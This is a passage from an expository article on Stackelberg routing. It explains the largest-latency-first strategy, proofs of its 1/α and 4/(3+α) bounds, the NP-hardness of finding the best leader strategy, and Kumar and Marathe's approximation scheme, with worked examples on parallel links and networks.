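| 10% | 10 | 1.93 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.67 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.37 | 1.90 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

### What the guarantee means for a manager

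If a manager controls a quarter of the traffic on parallel links, LLF keeps the total latency within four times the optimum, however steep the latencies are. Without a leader, there is no such limit. The guarantee is most useful when latencies may be very steep and the manager controls a substantial share of the traffic, since at 1 per cent control the bound is a hundred times the optimum.

The ratio compares the result with full control, so the manager cannot use it to predict how much the leader will reduce total latency. In the instance above, the guarantee holds even though the leader achieves no reduction. When selfish routing is already fairly efficient, the guarantee improves on it only if the leader controls most of the traffic. If total latency at the selfish equilibrium is 15 per cent above the optimum, 1/α is below 1.15 only when the leader controls more than 87 per cent of the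 traffic. For linear latencies the price of anarchy is 4/3, so the general guarantee is an improvement only above 75 per cent. Even with less control, however, using LLF does not make the worst case worse. Bonifaci and colleagues cite a result of Correa and Stier-Moses that opt-restricted strategies, which include LLF and Scale, never increase the price of anarchy.

The worst case also depends on an exact match between the leader's share and the capacity of the steep link. With latencies 1 and (2x)¹⁰⁰, a leader with half of the traffic cannot reduce the total latency below 1.9 times the optimum. A leader with 51 per cent can send all of its traffic over the constant link and leave 0.49 units on the steep one, where the latency falls from 1 to 0.13. The total latency then falls from 1 to 0.575, which is 9 per cent above the optimum, although the guarantee of 1/α improves only from 2 to 1.96.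 A manager who knows the latency functions should therefore compute the result for the actual links instead of relying on 1/α.

*Experimental Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (Kaporis, Kirousis and colleagues, 2005) measured the share of jobs a leader must control to reach the optimum, using large numbers of randomly generated sets of five machines. With linear latencies, the leader needed about half of the jobs on average, a share for which the general guarantee is only that the cost is at most twice the optimum. The average rose to 60 per cent for sets on which selfish scheduling cost at least 1.2 times the optimum. For machines that behave as simple queues, the average fell from 57 per cent over all sets to 44 per cent over the inefficient ones. A high cost of selfishness therefore does not by itself mean that a leader needs a great deal of control.

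Kaporis and colleagues also tested a variant of LLF. The leader first identifies the machines that the followers would leave empty even without the leader's jobs. If the optimal loads of these machines add up to at least the leader's share, the leader spreads its jobs over them to minimize latency, instead of filling one machine after another. Otherwise it uses ordinary LLF. On linear machines, the variant did better than LLF in a third of the sets, and in 62 per cent of those where selfishness raised latency more. The average reductions in total latency were small, at 0.5 and 0.9 per cent respectively. The two strategies were compared only with each other, so these figures do not show how far either is from the leader's best possible strategy.

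## Why largest latency first costs at most 1/α times the optimum

Roughgarden's theorem covers any set of parallel links whose latency functions are continuous, nonnegative and nondecreasing. Let one unit of traffic travel over them (we can rescale any other total to one), let the followers be negligibly small, and let the leader assign a fraction α > 0 by LLF. If o is the optimal flow, s the leader's loads and t the followers' response, then

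C(s + t) ≤ C(o)/α

Many statements of the result also assume that xℓ(x) is convex on every link. The leader needs convexity only to compute o efficiently, and the bound holds without it.

Roughgarden proved the theorem by induction on the number of machines. Swamy later found a proof, a few lines long, that compares latencies directly. One small instance is enough to check every step of both proofs.

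### Three links and a leader with half the traffic

One unit of traffic is split among three links, A, B and C, with latencies 8, 2 + 10x and 10x. In the optimal flow all three have marginal cost 8, which gives loads of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and a total latency of 2.4 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 5.5. Without a leader, selfish users put nothing on A, 0.4 on B and 0.6 on C. B and C then both have latency 6, so the total latency is also 6.

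A leader with half of the traffic first fills link A, meaning that it puts A's entire optimal load there. It sends its remaining 0.2 units to link B, which has the next highest latency in the optimal flow. The followers then send 0.05 units to B and 0.45 to C, so that both links have latency 4.5.

| Link | Latency function | Optimal load | Latency at optimal load | Leader's load | Followers' load | Latency with leader |
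|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 2 + 10x | 0.3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| C | 10x | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

The total latency is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 5.55. The theorem guarantees only that it is at most 5.5/0.5 = 11.

### Followers can stay off a filled machine

Roughgarden's induction removes machines that the followers do not use, so he first needs a lemma showing that such a machine exists. If the leader fills the machine m that has the highest latency in the optimal flow, then at least one equilibrium response sends no followers to m.

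Let L be the followers' common latency. It cannot exceed ℓₘ(oₘ), the latency of the slowest machine in the optimal flow. If it did, every machine would have latency below L in the optimal flow. Once the followers have chosen their machines, every machine has latency at least L, since followers would otherwise move to it. Latencies never fall as loads grow, so every machine would carry more than its optimal load. That is impossible because the two flows have the same total.

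Now suppose that some followers use the filled machine m. Its load is above oₘ, so its latency L is at least ℓₘ(oₘ). Since L is also at most ℓₘ(oₘ), L = ℓₘ(oₘ), and the followers on m have not raised its latency. If the latency of m strictly increases with load, this is a contradiction, which completes the proof.

If the latency is flat there, we can move the followers on machine m to other machines. Machine m carries more than its optimal load, so other machines carry less than theirs, and their combined shortfall is at least the number of followers on m. Each of these machines has latency at least L now and would have latency at most ℓₘ(oₘ) = L at its optimal load, so its latency is L at every load between the two. The followers on m can therefore move to these machines without exceeding their optimal loads or changing any latency, and the result is an equilibrium with no followers on m.

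The lemma guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists, since there can be others. For example, if two machines both have constant latency 1 and the leader fills one, the followers may still use either. Their choice does not affect the bound, because all equilibrium responses to the same leader strategy have the same total latency.

In the example the leader fills link A, and the followers stay away because A has latency 8 while they can have 4.5.

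### The induction

With one machine there is only one possible flow, and if α = 1 the leader imposes the optimal flow. Otherwise, we assume the theorem holds for every smaller set of machines, with any amount of traffic and any share of it controlled by the leader.

Suppose first that followers use every machine. All machines then have latency L, so the total latency is L. We may assume that the leader has not filled the slowest machine, since the lemma would otherwise give an equilibrium with the same total latency in which that machine has no followers. So the leader has put all of its traffic on the slowest machine, and oₘ is greater than α. We already know that ℓₘ(oₘ) is at least L. The slowest machine therefore contributes oₘℓₘ(oₘ) ≥ αL to the total latency of the optimal flow, so C(o) ≥ αL = αC(s + t).

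In the other case, at least one machine has no followers. The machines without followers form the first group, and those with followers form the second. Let β₁ and β₂ be the amounts of leader traffic in the two groups, so that β₁ + β₂ = α, and let C₁ and C₂ be the groups' contributions to the total latency. The second group carries 1 − β₁ units at latency L, so C₂ = (1 − β₁)L. No machine in the first group has latency below L, so C₁ ≥ β₁L.

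If the leader has filled every machine in the first group, the optimal flow has the same loads there and the same cost C₁. In the second group, the optimal loads are also the optimal way to route the remaining 1 − β₁ units. The leader's loads there are exactly what LLF prescribes for a leader with a share of β₂/(1 − β₁). The second group has fewer machines, so by the induction hypothesis its optimal cost is at least

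[β₂/(1 − β₁)] · C₂ = β₂L

Adding the two groups gives C(o) ≥ C₁ + β₂L. To finish, we need this lower bound to be at least α times the cost of the induced flow:

α(C₁ + C₂) ≤ C₁ + β₂L

C₁ has coefficient α on the left and 1 on the right, so the inequality is hardest to satisfy when C₁ takes its smallest possible value, β₁L. The left side is then α[β₁L + (1 − β₁)L] = αL, and the right side is β₁L + β₂L = αL. The two sides are equal in this worst case, so the inequality always holds.

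In the example, the first group contains only link A, with β₁ = 0.3 and C₁ = 2.4. Links B and C form the second group, with β₂ = 0.2 and C₂ = 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15. On this smaller instance, followers use both links, and the leader has not filled the slower one, B. B alone contributes 1.5 to the optimal cost, which is more than β₂L = 0.9, as required. The optimal cost of all three links is therefore at least 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3. This is more than half of the induced cost, 2.775, so the final inequality holds too.

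Roughgarden's thesis applies this argument whenever some machine has no followers, but it works as written only if the leader has filled all such machines. On Pigou's links, with latencies 1 and x, a leader with a quarter of the traffic puts 0.25 on the constant link, whose optimal load is 0.5. The followers all take the other link, which then carries 0.75 instead of its optimal 0.5, so applying the induction hypothesis compares the wrong amounts of traffic. The inequality C(o) ≥ C₁ + β₂L still holds here, since the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.25. Swamy's comparison of latencies proves it in general.

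### Swamy's proof

Swamy's proof centres on Lg, the smallest latency in the optimal flow among the links the leader uses. In the example, the leader uses links A and B, whose latencies in the optimal flow are 8 and 5, so Lg = 5. The proof needs no induction and no lemma about filled machines.

**Lg is at most C(o)/α.** LLF never puts more than the optimal load on a link, so we can regard the leader's α units as part of the optimal flow. In that flow each of these units has latency at least Lg. Together they contribute at least αLg to the optimal cost:

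C(o) ≥ s₁ℓ₁(o₁) + … + sₘℓₘ(oₘ) ≥ αLg

In the example these three quantities are 5.5, 3.4 and 2.5.

**The followers' latency L is at most Lg.** Let k be the link whose latency in the optimal flow is Lg; if there is a tie, take the one that LLF reaches last. LLF fills all the links before k in its ranking, so they carry at least their optimal loads. Link k and the links after it have latencies of at most Lg in the optimal flow. If L were greater than Lg, these links would all have higher latencies than in the optimal flow, so they would carry more than their optimal loads. The total traffic would then exceed one unit, which is impossible. In the example, L is 4.5 and Lg is 5.

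**The leader's total delay is at most C(o).** Every link the leader uses has a latency no higher than in the optimal flow. If followers also use the link, its latency is L, which is at most Lg and therefore at most the link's latency in the optimal flow. If followers do not use it, its load is at most the optimal load, so the same bound holds. The leader's total delay is thus at most the sum in the first step, which is at most C(o). In the example, the leader's delay is 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 3.3, compared with 3.4 at the optimal latencies.

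**The followers' total delay is at most (1 − α)C(o)/α.** The followers control 1 − α units of traffic, all with latency L ≤ Lg ≤ C(o)/α. In the example, their total delay is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25, and the bound is 5.5.

Adding the leader's and the followers' delays gives

C(s + t) ≤ C(o) + (1 − α)C(o)/α = C(o)/α

The same comparison repairs the induction. Each link in the group without followers carries at most its optimal load, so the leader's traffic there would cost at least C₁ at the optimal latencies. In the group with followers, each of the β₂ units of leader traffic would have a latency of at least Lg, and so at least L. The sum in Swamy's first step is therefore at least C₁ + β₂L, whether or not the leader has filled the first group. C(o) is at least that sum, which gives the missing inequality.

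The bound of 11 is far above the actual cost of 5.55 mostly because the estimate Lg ≤ C(o)/α is loose here, with 5 on the left and 11 on the right. To derive it, we drop the 2.1 that the rest of the traffic contributes to the optimal cost and replace link A's latency of 8 with 5. Both steps lose a negligible amount in the two-link instance that makes the theorem tight, because the leader uses only the constant link, which accounts for nearly all of the optimal cost.

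### Filling the links in the right order

The counting argument works only because LLF fills the slower links first. In the example, a Scale leader with half of the traffic uses all three links, so the smallest optimal latency among them is 4. But it puts only 0.15 on link A, which leaves 0.85 for B and C and raises the followers' latency to 5.25. The step L ≤ Lg therefore fails, and the total latency is 5.66 instead of 5.55.

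By contrast, Swamy's argument works for any flow o, not only an optimal one. If the leader ranks the links by their latency in o and fills them in that order, the total latency is at most C(o)/α. This is useful because standard methods find an optimal flow only to within a small error. If the total latency of the computed flow is 1 per cent above the optimum, the bound also rises by 1 per cent.

Both proofs need latencies that never fall as loads grow, since they repeatedly infer a higher load from a higher latency. Without this condition, the total latency of selfish routing may not be well defined. Roughgarden gives an example with three links, two with latency (x − ½)² + 1 and one with latency 2 − 2x, which falls to 0 when all the traffic uses it. One equilibrium splits the traffic between the first two links at a total latency of 1, and another puts all of it on the third at a total latency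 of 0. If latencies can jump, there may be no equilibrium. With one unit of traffic, let one link have latency 1 and the other have latency x below a full load and 2 at a full load. Any users on the first link would want to switch, but if they all did, the users on the second link would want to leave.

### Routes that share a link

On parallel links, followers cannot slow the leader's traffic on a link they do not use. This is why Roughgarden can remove links without followers and why Swamy can bound the leader's delay by C(o). In a network where routes overlap, followers can slow the leader's traffic even if they take a different route.

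Roughgarden shows the consequences on Braess's network. He leaves latency 1 on the links from s to w and from v to t, but the links from s to v and from w to t now have no latency until their load is almost 3/4, where it rises steeply but continuously to just under 1. A central planner can send about half of the traffic through both v and w, about a quarter through v only, and about a quarter through w only. This keeps the load on both steep links just below the point where their latency rises, so the total latency is about 1/2.

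When a leader controls half of the traffic, the followers always take the route through both v and w, which puts half a unit on each steep link. Each of the leader's routes also includes at least one steep link, so at least one of these links receives a quarter of a unit or more from the leader and reaches the critical load. If the leader sends a quarter of a unit from s to v to t, for instance, that traffic incurs a latency of almost 1 on the first link, mostly because of followers who then take a different route. Roughgarden checks all the leader's options and finds a total latency of at least about 5/4, which is 2.5 times the optimum, compared with a bound of 2 for parallel links. Swamy proved a slightly weaker bound for series-parallel networks.

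### What the leader has to know

Under LLF, the leader must know the latencies and the total demand, and an error in the demand can be serious. Suppose the latencies are 1 and x¹⁰⁰, and a leader with half a unit of traffic expects half a unit of followers. It puts 0.045 units on the constant link and the rest of its traffic on the steep link. If its forecast is right, this produces the optimal flow, with a total latency of 0.055.

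If 0.55 units of followers arrive instead, the load on the steep link rises to 1, and its latency is also 1. The total latency is then 1.05, ten times the optimum for the larger demand. The counting argument no longer applies, because every link can carry more than its planned load when total traffic exceeds the plan.

An overestimate does much less harm. If the leader plans for 1.05 units and only one unit arrives, it has put 0.095 units on the constant link, more than necessary, and the total latency is 0.095. When demand is below the plan, the links cannot all exceed their planned loads, so L ≤ Lg still holds. The total latency is therefore at most 1/α times the cost of the planned flow, where α is the leader's share of the planned demand. A leader who is unsure of the demand should plan for a high figure, at least when latencies are this steep.

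A leader who does not know the latency functions can sometimes produce a given target flow by trial and error. In *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014) consider the case where this leader knows the demand. The leader tries an assignment, observes the resulting equilibrium, and adjusts.

On parallel links with strictly increasing latencies, the leader begins by routing nothing. If the observed flow differs from the target, some links carry too much and others too little. The overloaded links must carry followers, because the leader never exceeds the target load. At the target loads, the overloaded links would be faster than they are now and the underloaded links would be slower. Followers would therefore avoid the underloaded links in the target flow, so the leader has to supply the whole target load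 on them. It fills one or more of these links and compares the resulting flow with the target again.

In the three-link example, the target is the optimal loads of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first trial gives loads of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Only link A is below its target, so the leader fills it to 0.3, and the second trial gives 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45. Link B is now below its target, so the leader fills it to 0.3 as well, and the third trial gives the target loads. Link A's constant latency causes no difficulty here. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the method never needs more trials than there are links and that it finds the smallest amount of leader traffic that produces the target.

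That amount is 0.6 in the example, so a leader with only half of the traffic would not reach the third trial. The method also requires a target flow, and a leader who does not know the latency functions cannot compute the optimal flow to use as the target. Learning the functions by experiment may be impractical in general networks. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that any deterministic method can need exponentially many trials to learn latencies that even approximately predict the followers' response to every leader assignment.

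## 2001 to 2002: linear latencies and the search for the best strategy

When latencies are linear, meaning ℓ(x) = ax + b with a and b nonnegative, the general guarantee of 1/α improves on the price of anarchy of 4/3 only if the leader controls more than three quarters of the traffic. Roughgarden therefore proved a separate bound for linear latencies on parallel links. LLF keeps the total latency to at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum, and this factor falls from 4/3 when the leader controls no traffic to 1 when it controls all of it.

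| Fraction controlled, α | General guarantee, 1/α | Guarantee for linear latencies, 4/(3 + α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.329 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.290 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.231 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.143 |
| 75% | 1.333 | 1.067 |
| 90% | 1.111 | 1.026 |

### Filling links in order of their constants

With linear latencies, we can compute both the selfish equilibrium and the optimal flow by increasing the traffic gradually from zero. We number the links so that b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₘ. The first selfish users all take link 1, which has the smallest constant. Once link 1 carries (b₂ − b₁)/a₁ units, its latency reaches b₂ and link 2 is equally attractive. New users then divide between the two links in proportion to 1/a₁ and 1/a₂, which keeps the latencies equal. After another (b₃ − b₂)(1/a₁ + 1/a₂) units, users also start taking link 3, and so on. A link with constant latency takes all further traffic once the latencies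 of the links in use reach that constant.

The optimal flow equalises marginal costs, 2ax + b, which have the same constants as the latencies but twice the slopes. The links therefore come into use in the same order, but each phase is half as long, so the optimal flow spreads to the slower links sooner.

Links A, B and C from the previous section have latencies 8, 2 + 10x and 10x. Selfish users put the first 0.2 units of traffic on C and split further traffic equally between B and C. They would start using A only after another 1.2 units, so one unit of traffic ends up as 0.4 on B and 0.6 on C. The optimal flow puts only the first 0.1 units on C alone, splits the next 0.6 equally between B and C, and sends the last 0.3 to A.

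This also simplifies the ranking that LLF needs. If M is the common marginal cost in the optimal flow, a link in use has 2ao + b = M, where o is its optimal load. Its latency ao + b is then (M + b)/2, so a link with a larger b is slower in the optimal flow. LLF can therefore rank the links by b alone, though it still needs the slopes to work out how much traffic to put on each link.

The computation takes on the order of m² steps because it has at most m phases, and each phase changes at most m loads. The result is exact, whereas general methods for finding an optimal flow leave a small error.

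### Why the bound is 4/(3 + α)

Let the total traffic be one unit, and let L be the followers' common latency. We can assume b₁ = 0, since subtracting b₁ from every latency lowers the cost of every flow by the same amount and can only raise the ratio of a larger cost to a smaller one.

Roughgarden again used induction on the number of links. If some link has no followers, the argument is the same as for the 1/α bound, except that the factor from the induction hypothesis changes from β to (3 + β)/4, where β is the leader's share of the traffic on the links with followers.

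The other case, in which followers use every link, needs a new argument. The induced flow is then the ordinary selfish equilibrium, with cost L, and all of the leader's traffic is on link m, the one with the largest constant. The proof of the 1/α bound counted only link m's part of the optimal cost, which is at least αL. Here we must show that the optimal cost is at least (3 + α)L/4. When α is small, this is about 3L/4, while αL is close to zero, so the proof has to count the other links as well.

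Roughgarden therefore removed link 1, which carries n₁ units at equilibrium, all of them followers. The leader's assignment is still the one that LLF prescribes for the remaining links, where its share is α/(1 − n₁). By the induction hypothesis, the optimal cost of routing 1 − n₁ units over these links is at least

¼[3 + α/(1 − n₁)] · (1 − n₁)L = ¼[3(1 − n₁) + α]L

The optimal flow for all the links puts only o₁ ≤ n₁ on link 1, so the other links must carry n₁ − o₁ more. Each extra unit there has a marginal cost of at least L. Link 1 itself costs a₁o₁², where a₁n₁ = L. Altogether,

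C(o) ≥ ¼[3(1 − n₁) + α]L + (n₁ − o₁)L + a₁o₁²

The last two terms are smallest when o₁ = n₁/2, where they sum to ¾n₁L. The right side becomes (3 + α)L/4, as required. Link 1 thus contributes the same factor of 3/4 as Pigou's example, where the optimum also moves half the traffic off the congested link.

The first case has the same gap as the 1/α induction, since the leader may have only partly filled a link that followers avoid. Extending the short proof of the 4/3 bound by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses closes the gap and proves the whole theorem without induction. Let f be the induced flow, and fix all latencies at their values under f.

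1. At these fixed latencies, the optimal flow o costs at least C(f). Every link has latency at least L, and any link slower than L has no followers, so it carries at most its optimal load. Changing from f to o therefore moves no traffic off the links that are slower than L.
2. The cost of o at the fixed latencies exceeds C(o) only because of links that carry more in f than in o. As in the original proof, the excess on such a link is at most a quarter of the link's cost under f.
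3. The leader has no traffic on these overloaded links. At latency L, a link with a positive slope carries (L − b)/a, which exceeds its optimal load (M − b)/(2a) exactly when b < 2L − M. If one link is overloaded, so is every link with a smaller constant. If the leader used an overloaded link, it would also have filled all the links ranked before it, and the total traffic would exceed one unit.

The overloaded links therefore carry at most 1 − α units, all at latency L. Since C(f) is at least L, we get

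C(f) ≤ C(o) + ¼(1 − α)L ≤ C(o) + ¼(1 − α)C(f)

which rearranges to C(f) ≤ 4C(o)/(3 + α). On links A, B and C, with a leader who controls half of the traffic, this bound is 6.29. LLF achieves 5.55, and selfish routing without a leader costs 6.

No strategy can guarantee a total latency below 4/(3 + α) times the optimum. The example uses the same two links that showed the limit of 1/α, but with exponent 1, so that their latencies are 1 and x/(1 − α). As before, a leader with α units cannot reduce the total latency below 1. The optimal flow puts (1 − α)/2 units on the second link and has a total latency of (3 + α)/4.

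This worst case is less sensitive to the leader's share of the traffic than the one with steep latencies. With latencies 1 and 2x, raising the leader's share from 50 to 51 per cent reduces the total latency only from 1 to 0.99. With latencies 1 and (2x)¹⁰⁰, the same increase reduces it to 0.575.

### When LLF is not the best strategy

LLF has the lowest worst-case ratio, but on a particular set of machines another strategy may do better. Roughgarden's example has three machines with latencies x, 1 + x and 1 + x, and one unit of jobs. The optimal loads are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, for a total latency of 5/6. Without a leader, all jobs go to the first machine, and the total latency is 1.

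Suppose the leader controls a sixth of the jobs. LLF sends them all to one of the two slower machines, which fills it to its optimal load. The followers send the other 5/6 to the first machine, so the total latency is 25/36 + 7/36 = 8/9. If the leader instead divides its jobs equally between the two slower machines, the followers still use only the first machine, but the latency of the leader's jobs falls from 7/6 to 13/12. The total latency is then 7/8, and no other strategy does better.

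Filling a machine to its optimal load helps when it keeps followers away. Here the followers would avoid both slow machines anyway, so LLF only crowds the leader's own jobs. Kaporis and colleagues started from this example to design a variant of LLF that spreads the leader's jobs over machines the followers would leave empty. In their experiments with random sets of linear machines, the variant beat LLF mostly when the leader controlled a small share of the jobs. That share averaged 13 per cent in the sets where the variant won, or 31 per cent among those with a price of anarchy of at least 1.2.

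Kaporis and colleagues also tested machines that behave as simple queues. The variant beat LLF in 19 per cent of all sets and in 43 per cent of those where selfish scheduling produced a total latency at least 1.2 times the optimum. It reduced total latency by an average of 0.8 per cent over all sets and 1.2 per cent over the inefficient ones. These gains are small, but the variant takes little extra computation.

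If the followers would use every machine, the variant is the same as LLF. The leader must then choose which machines to take away from them, and choosing well can be very hard.

### Choosing machines is as hard as splitting integers

When the leader cannot reach the optimum, finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for parallel links with linear latencies. Roughgarden proved this by showing that a method for finding the best strategy would also solve a known NP-hard problem about integers.

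That problem is a variant of Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the variant, one group must have a third of the total and the other two thirds. This is at least as hard as Partition. Given integers with an even total T, add two more, T and 5T/2, which brings the total to 9T/2. A group with a third of this must add up to 3T/2. It cannot include 5T/2, which is too large, and it must include the added T, because the original integers add up to only T. The rest of the group must be original integers that add up to T/2, so such a group exists exactly when the original list can be split equally.

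Let a₁, …, aₙ be the integers in such a one-third problem, with total A. Roughgarden constructed one machine for each integer, with latency 4 + x/aᵢ, and one more machine with latency 3x/A. The total load is 2A, and the leader controls a quarter of it, or A/2. Without a leader, every machine has latency 4.5 and the total latency is 9A. The optimal flow has total latency 8A, but the leader would need to control half of the load to reach it.

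A group of the numbered machines whose integers add up to λA can share its load so that it behaves like a single machine with latency 4 + x/(λA). If the leader takes over such a group and spreads all of its jobs over it in this way, the jobs have a latency of 4 + 1/(2λ). For λ of at least 1/2, the followers stay off these machines, and their own latency is 4 + 1/(8 − 6λ). Adding the two parts gives a total latency of

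8A + A/[λ(4 − 3λ)]

The total latency is smallest at λ = 2/3, where it equals 8.75A. If the leader takes over fewer machines, its own jobs crowd them, and if it takes over more, the load on each comes closer to what selfish jobs would have put there. At λ = 1 the loads are those of the selfish equilibrium, so the leader achieves nothing. With λ below 1/2, the total latency is above 8.8A, even if the leader puts some of its jobs elsewhere.

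The leader can therefore reach a total latency of 8.75A only if some of the integers add up to exactly two thirds of their total, A. With the integers 1, 2 and 3, A is 6, and the leader reaches 52.5 by taking over the machines for 1 and 3. With two integers of 3, A is still 6, but no group adds up to 4, so the leader's best strategy is to take over one of the two machines, for a total latency of 52.8.

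### A strategy within 1 per cent of the best

The two totals in this example differ by only 0.6 per cent. Roughgarden proved that no efficient method can find the exact best strategy unless all NP problems have efficient methods, but his proof does not rule out an efficient method for finding a strategy very close to the best. He left open whether such a method exists, and Kumar and Marathe, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found one within the year.

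Their algorithm is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any error ε above zero, it finds a leader strategy whose total latency is at most 1 + ε times that of the best leader strategy, in time polynomial in the number of links and 1/ε. LLF also comes within a known factor of the best strategy, since no strategy beats the optimum, but α fixes this factor. When latencies are linear and the leader controls half of the traffic, the theorem guarantees only that LLF's total latency is at most 14 per cent above the best strategy's. A manager who uses the scheme can choose an error of 1 per cent and accept a longer computation.

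The scheme covers polynomial latencies with nonnegative coefficients. For the analysis, Kumar and Marathe also require the coefficients and exponents to be moderate, so that a small error in a link's load causes only a small error in its latency. Without this restriction, a link could have latency x¹⁰⁰⁰, and 1 per cent more load would multiply its latency by about 21,000.

They begin with what must be true of the best strategy. All links that followers use have the same latency L. On the links that only the leader uses, the marginal cost has a common value D, since otherwise the leader could reduce the total by moving some of its traffic between them. These links also have latency at least L. Let S be the amount of traffic on them. If we knew L, D and S, only one choice would remain for each link, namely whether the followers or only the leader should use it:

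1. For each link, compute the load at which its latency is L. It carries this load if followers use it.
2. Compute the load at which its marginal cost is D. It carries this load if only the leader uses it, which is allowed only if its latency is then at least L.
3. Choose the cheapest set of leader-only links whose loads add up to S, such that the loads of the other links add up to the rest of the traffic.

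The third step is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one selects items of given sizes and costs to meet a limit on total size. Kumar and Marathe solve it by dynamic programming. They go through the links one at a time and record the lowest-cost selection that produces each pair of running totals. They round the loads to multiples of a small unit to keep the number of pairs small.

The values of L, D and S are not known in advance, so the scheme tries all combinations of powers of a number slightly above 1 (such as 1.001, 1.001², 1.001³ and so on), one of which must be close to the right combination. Because of the rounding, the selected loads may not match the leader's traffic exactly, so the scheme adjusts them slightly at the end. Most of the proof shows that these errors together raise the total latency by at most a factor of 1 + ε.

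For Roughgarden's machines with the integers 1, 2 and 3, the right values are L = 4.25, D = 5.5 and S = 3. With these values, a numbered machine carries aᵢ/4 if followers use it and 3aᵢ/4 if only the leader does. The leader-only loads add up to 3 exactly when the chosen integers add up to 4, so the third step is the same as the original integer problem.

The scheme does not solve that problem efficiently when the integers are long. If the best group misses two thirds of the total by 1, the total latency is higher by a fraction of only about 0.2/A². For integers that add up to a million, this is two parts in ten trillion. Detecting this difference would require a correspondingly small ε, and the scheme's running time would then grow with A itself instead of with the number of digits in A. A network manager does not need such precision, so on parallel links with moderately steep latencies the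 NP-hardness matters little in practice.

Kumar and Marathe extended the method to layered networks, in which every link leads from one layer to the next and each layer has at most a fixed number of junctions. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed ε, but it can grow much faster as ε shrinks. The number of combinations to try also rises steeply with the number of junctions in a layer.

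### A leader who moves again

In all these strategies, the leader cannot change its assignment after the followers respond. Kumar and Marathe also considered a leader who moves first, lets the followers settle, and then reassigns its own traffic while the followers stay where they are. This leader can always do at least as well as one who moves only once, and sometimes much better.

With one unit of traffic and latencies 1 and 2x, a leader who controls half of the traffic and moves once cannot improve on the equilibrium, but a leader who controls a quarter and moves twice can reach the optimum. The leader first puts its quarter on the second link. The followers add another quarter there and put the remaining half on the constant link, so that both latencies are 1. The leader then moves its traffic to the constant link, which gives the optimal loads of 3/4 and 1/4.

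Kumar and Marathe show that, in general, this leader can reach the optimum if it controls at least as much traffic as would have to move to make the equilibrium optimal. It first places its traffic on the overused links to keep other traffic off them, then moves it elsewhere. If it controls less traffic and latencies can be arbitrarily steep, the total latency may still be close to 1/α times the optimum, the same worst case as for a leader who moves once.

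However, the two-move strategy works only if the followers cannot move again. In the example, those on the constant link have a latency of 1, while the second link now has a latency of 1/2. Commuters would notice this and switch within days, so the strategy is better suited to jobs that cannot leave a machine once assigned. If the leader moves only once, the outcome lasts, because the followers have already made their best response to the leader's final assignment.

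## 2006 to 2010: networks in which partial control still works

The guarantee of 1/α for parallel links fails once routes share links, as Roughgarden's version of Braess's network shows. In his thesis, Roughgarden asked whether a weaker guarantee exists, namely a function g such that a leader can always keep the total latency within g(α) times the optimum on every network with one origin and one destination. The function could grow arbitrarily fast as α shrinks but could not depend on the size of the network.

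Bonifaci and colleagues proved that partial control comes with no general guarantee when latencies are unrestricted. It does come with one if either the shape of the network or the steepness of its latencies is restricted.

### Assigning routes instead of links

In a network the leader chooses routes, so LLF needs a new definition. Swamy starts with the optimal flow for all the traffic and finds the slowest route that still has some of this flow unassigned. The leader sends traffic over that route until one of the links reaches its optimal load, then moves to the next slowest route, and stops when it has no traffic left. This strategy is opt-restricted, since the leader never puts more traffic on a link than the optimal flow does. Correa and Stier-Moses, in *Stackelberg Routing in Atomic Network Games*, instead use a linear program to find the routing of α units that has the highest total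 latency, measured at the latencies of the optimal flow, without exceeding the optimal load on any link. Both definitions give the original LLF on parallel links.

One of their examples has three routes for one unit of traffic, a third of which the leader controls. The first route is a direct link with latency 1 + 3x. The other two share a first link with latency 2x, then one continues on a link with latency 1 and the other on a link with latency x.

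| Link | Latency function | Optimal load | Leader's load | Followers' load | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 + 3x | 0.4 | 0.233 | 0.083 | 0.317 |
| Common | 2x | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.683 |
| Constant | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Variable | x | 0.5 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

In the optimal flow, the direct route and the route over the constant link both have latency 2.2, and the route over the variable link has latency 1.7. The leader fills the route over the constant link and puts the rest of its traffic on the direct link. The followers then overload the common link, which carries 0.683 units instead of the optimal 0.6, and the leader's traffic on the route over the constant link has latency 2.37 instead of 2.2. On parallel links, the leader's traffic under LLF never has a higher latency than in the optimal flow, and Swamy's short proof of the 1/α bound relies on this.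 The harm here is small, since the total latency is 1.99, compared with 1.95 at the optimum and 2 without a leader.

In networks with several origins and destinations, it also matters whose traffic the leader controls. Under a weak strategy, the leader controls a fraction α of the traffic between each origin and its destination. Under a strong strategy, it controls a fraction α of the total traffic, and may take all the traffic of some pairs and none of others. A road authority whose volunteers are spread evenly over all journeys can use only weak strategies. Scale is weak, while LLF is in general strong, because the slowest routes may all belong to a few pairs. Weak and strong strategies are the same when there is only one pair, and Roughgarden limited his question to that case because he already knew of networks with many pairs on which weak strategies do badly.

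### Series-parallel networks

A series-parallel network is a single link from origin to destination, or any network built from such links by joining networks in series or in parallel. When two networks are joined in series, the destination of one becomes the origin of the other. When they are joined in parallel, they share an origin and a destination. The example above is series-parallel, but Braess's network is not, because its link from v to w connects the middles of two parallel routes.

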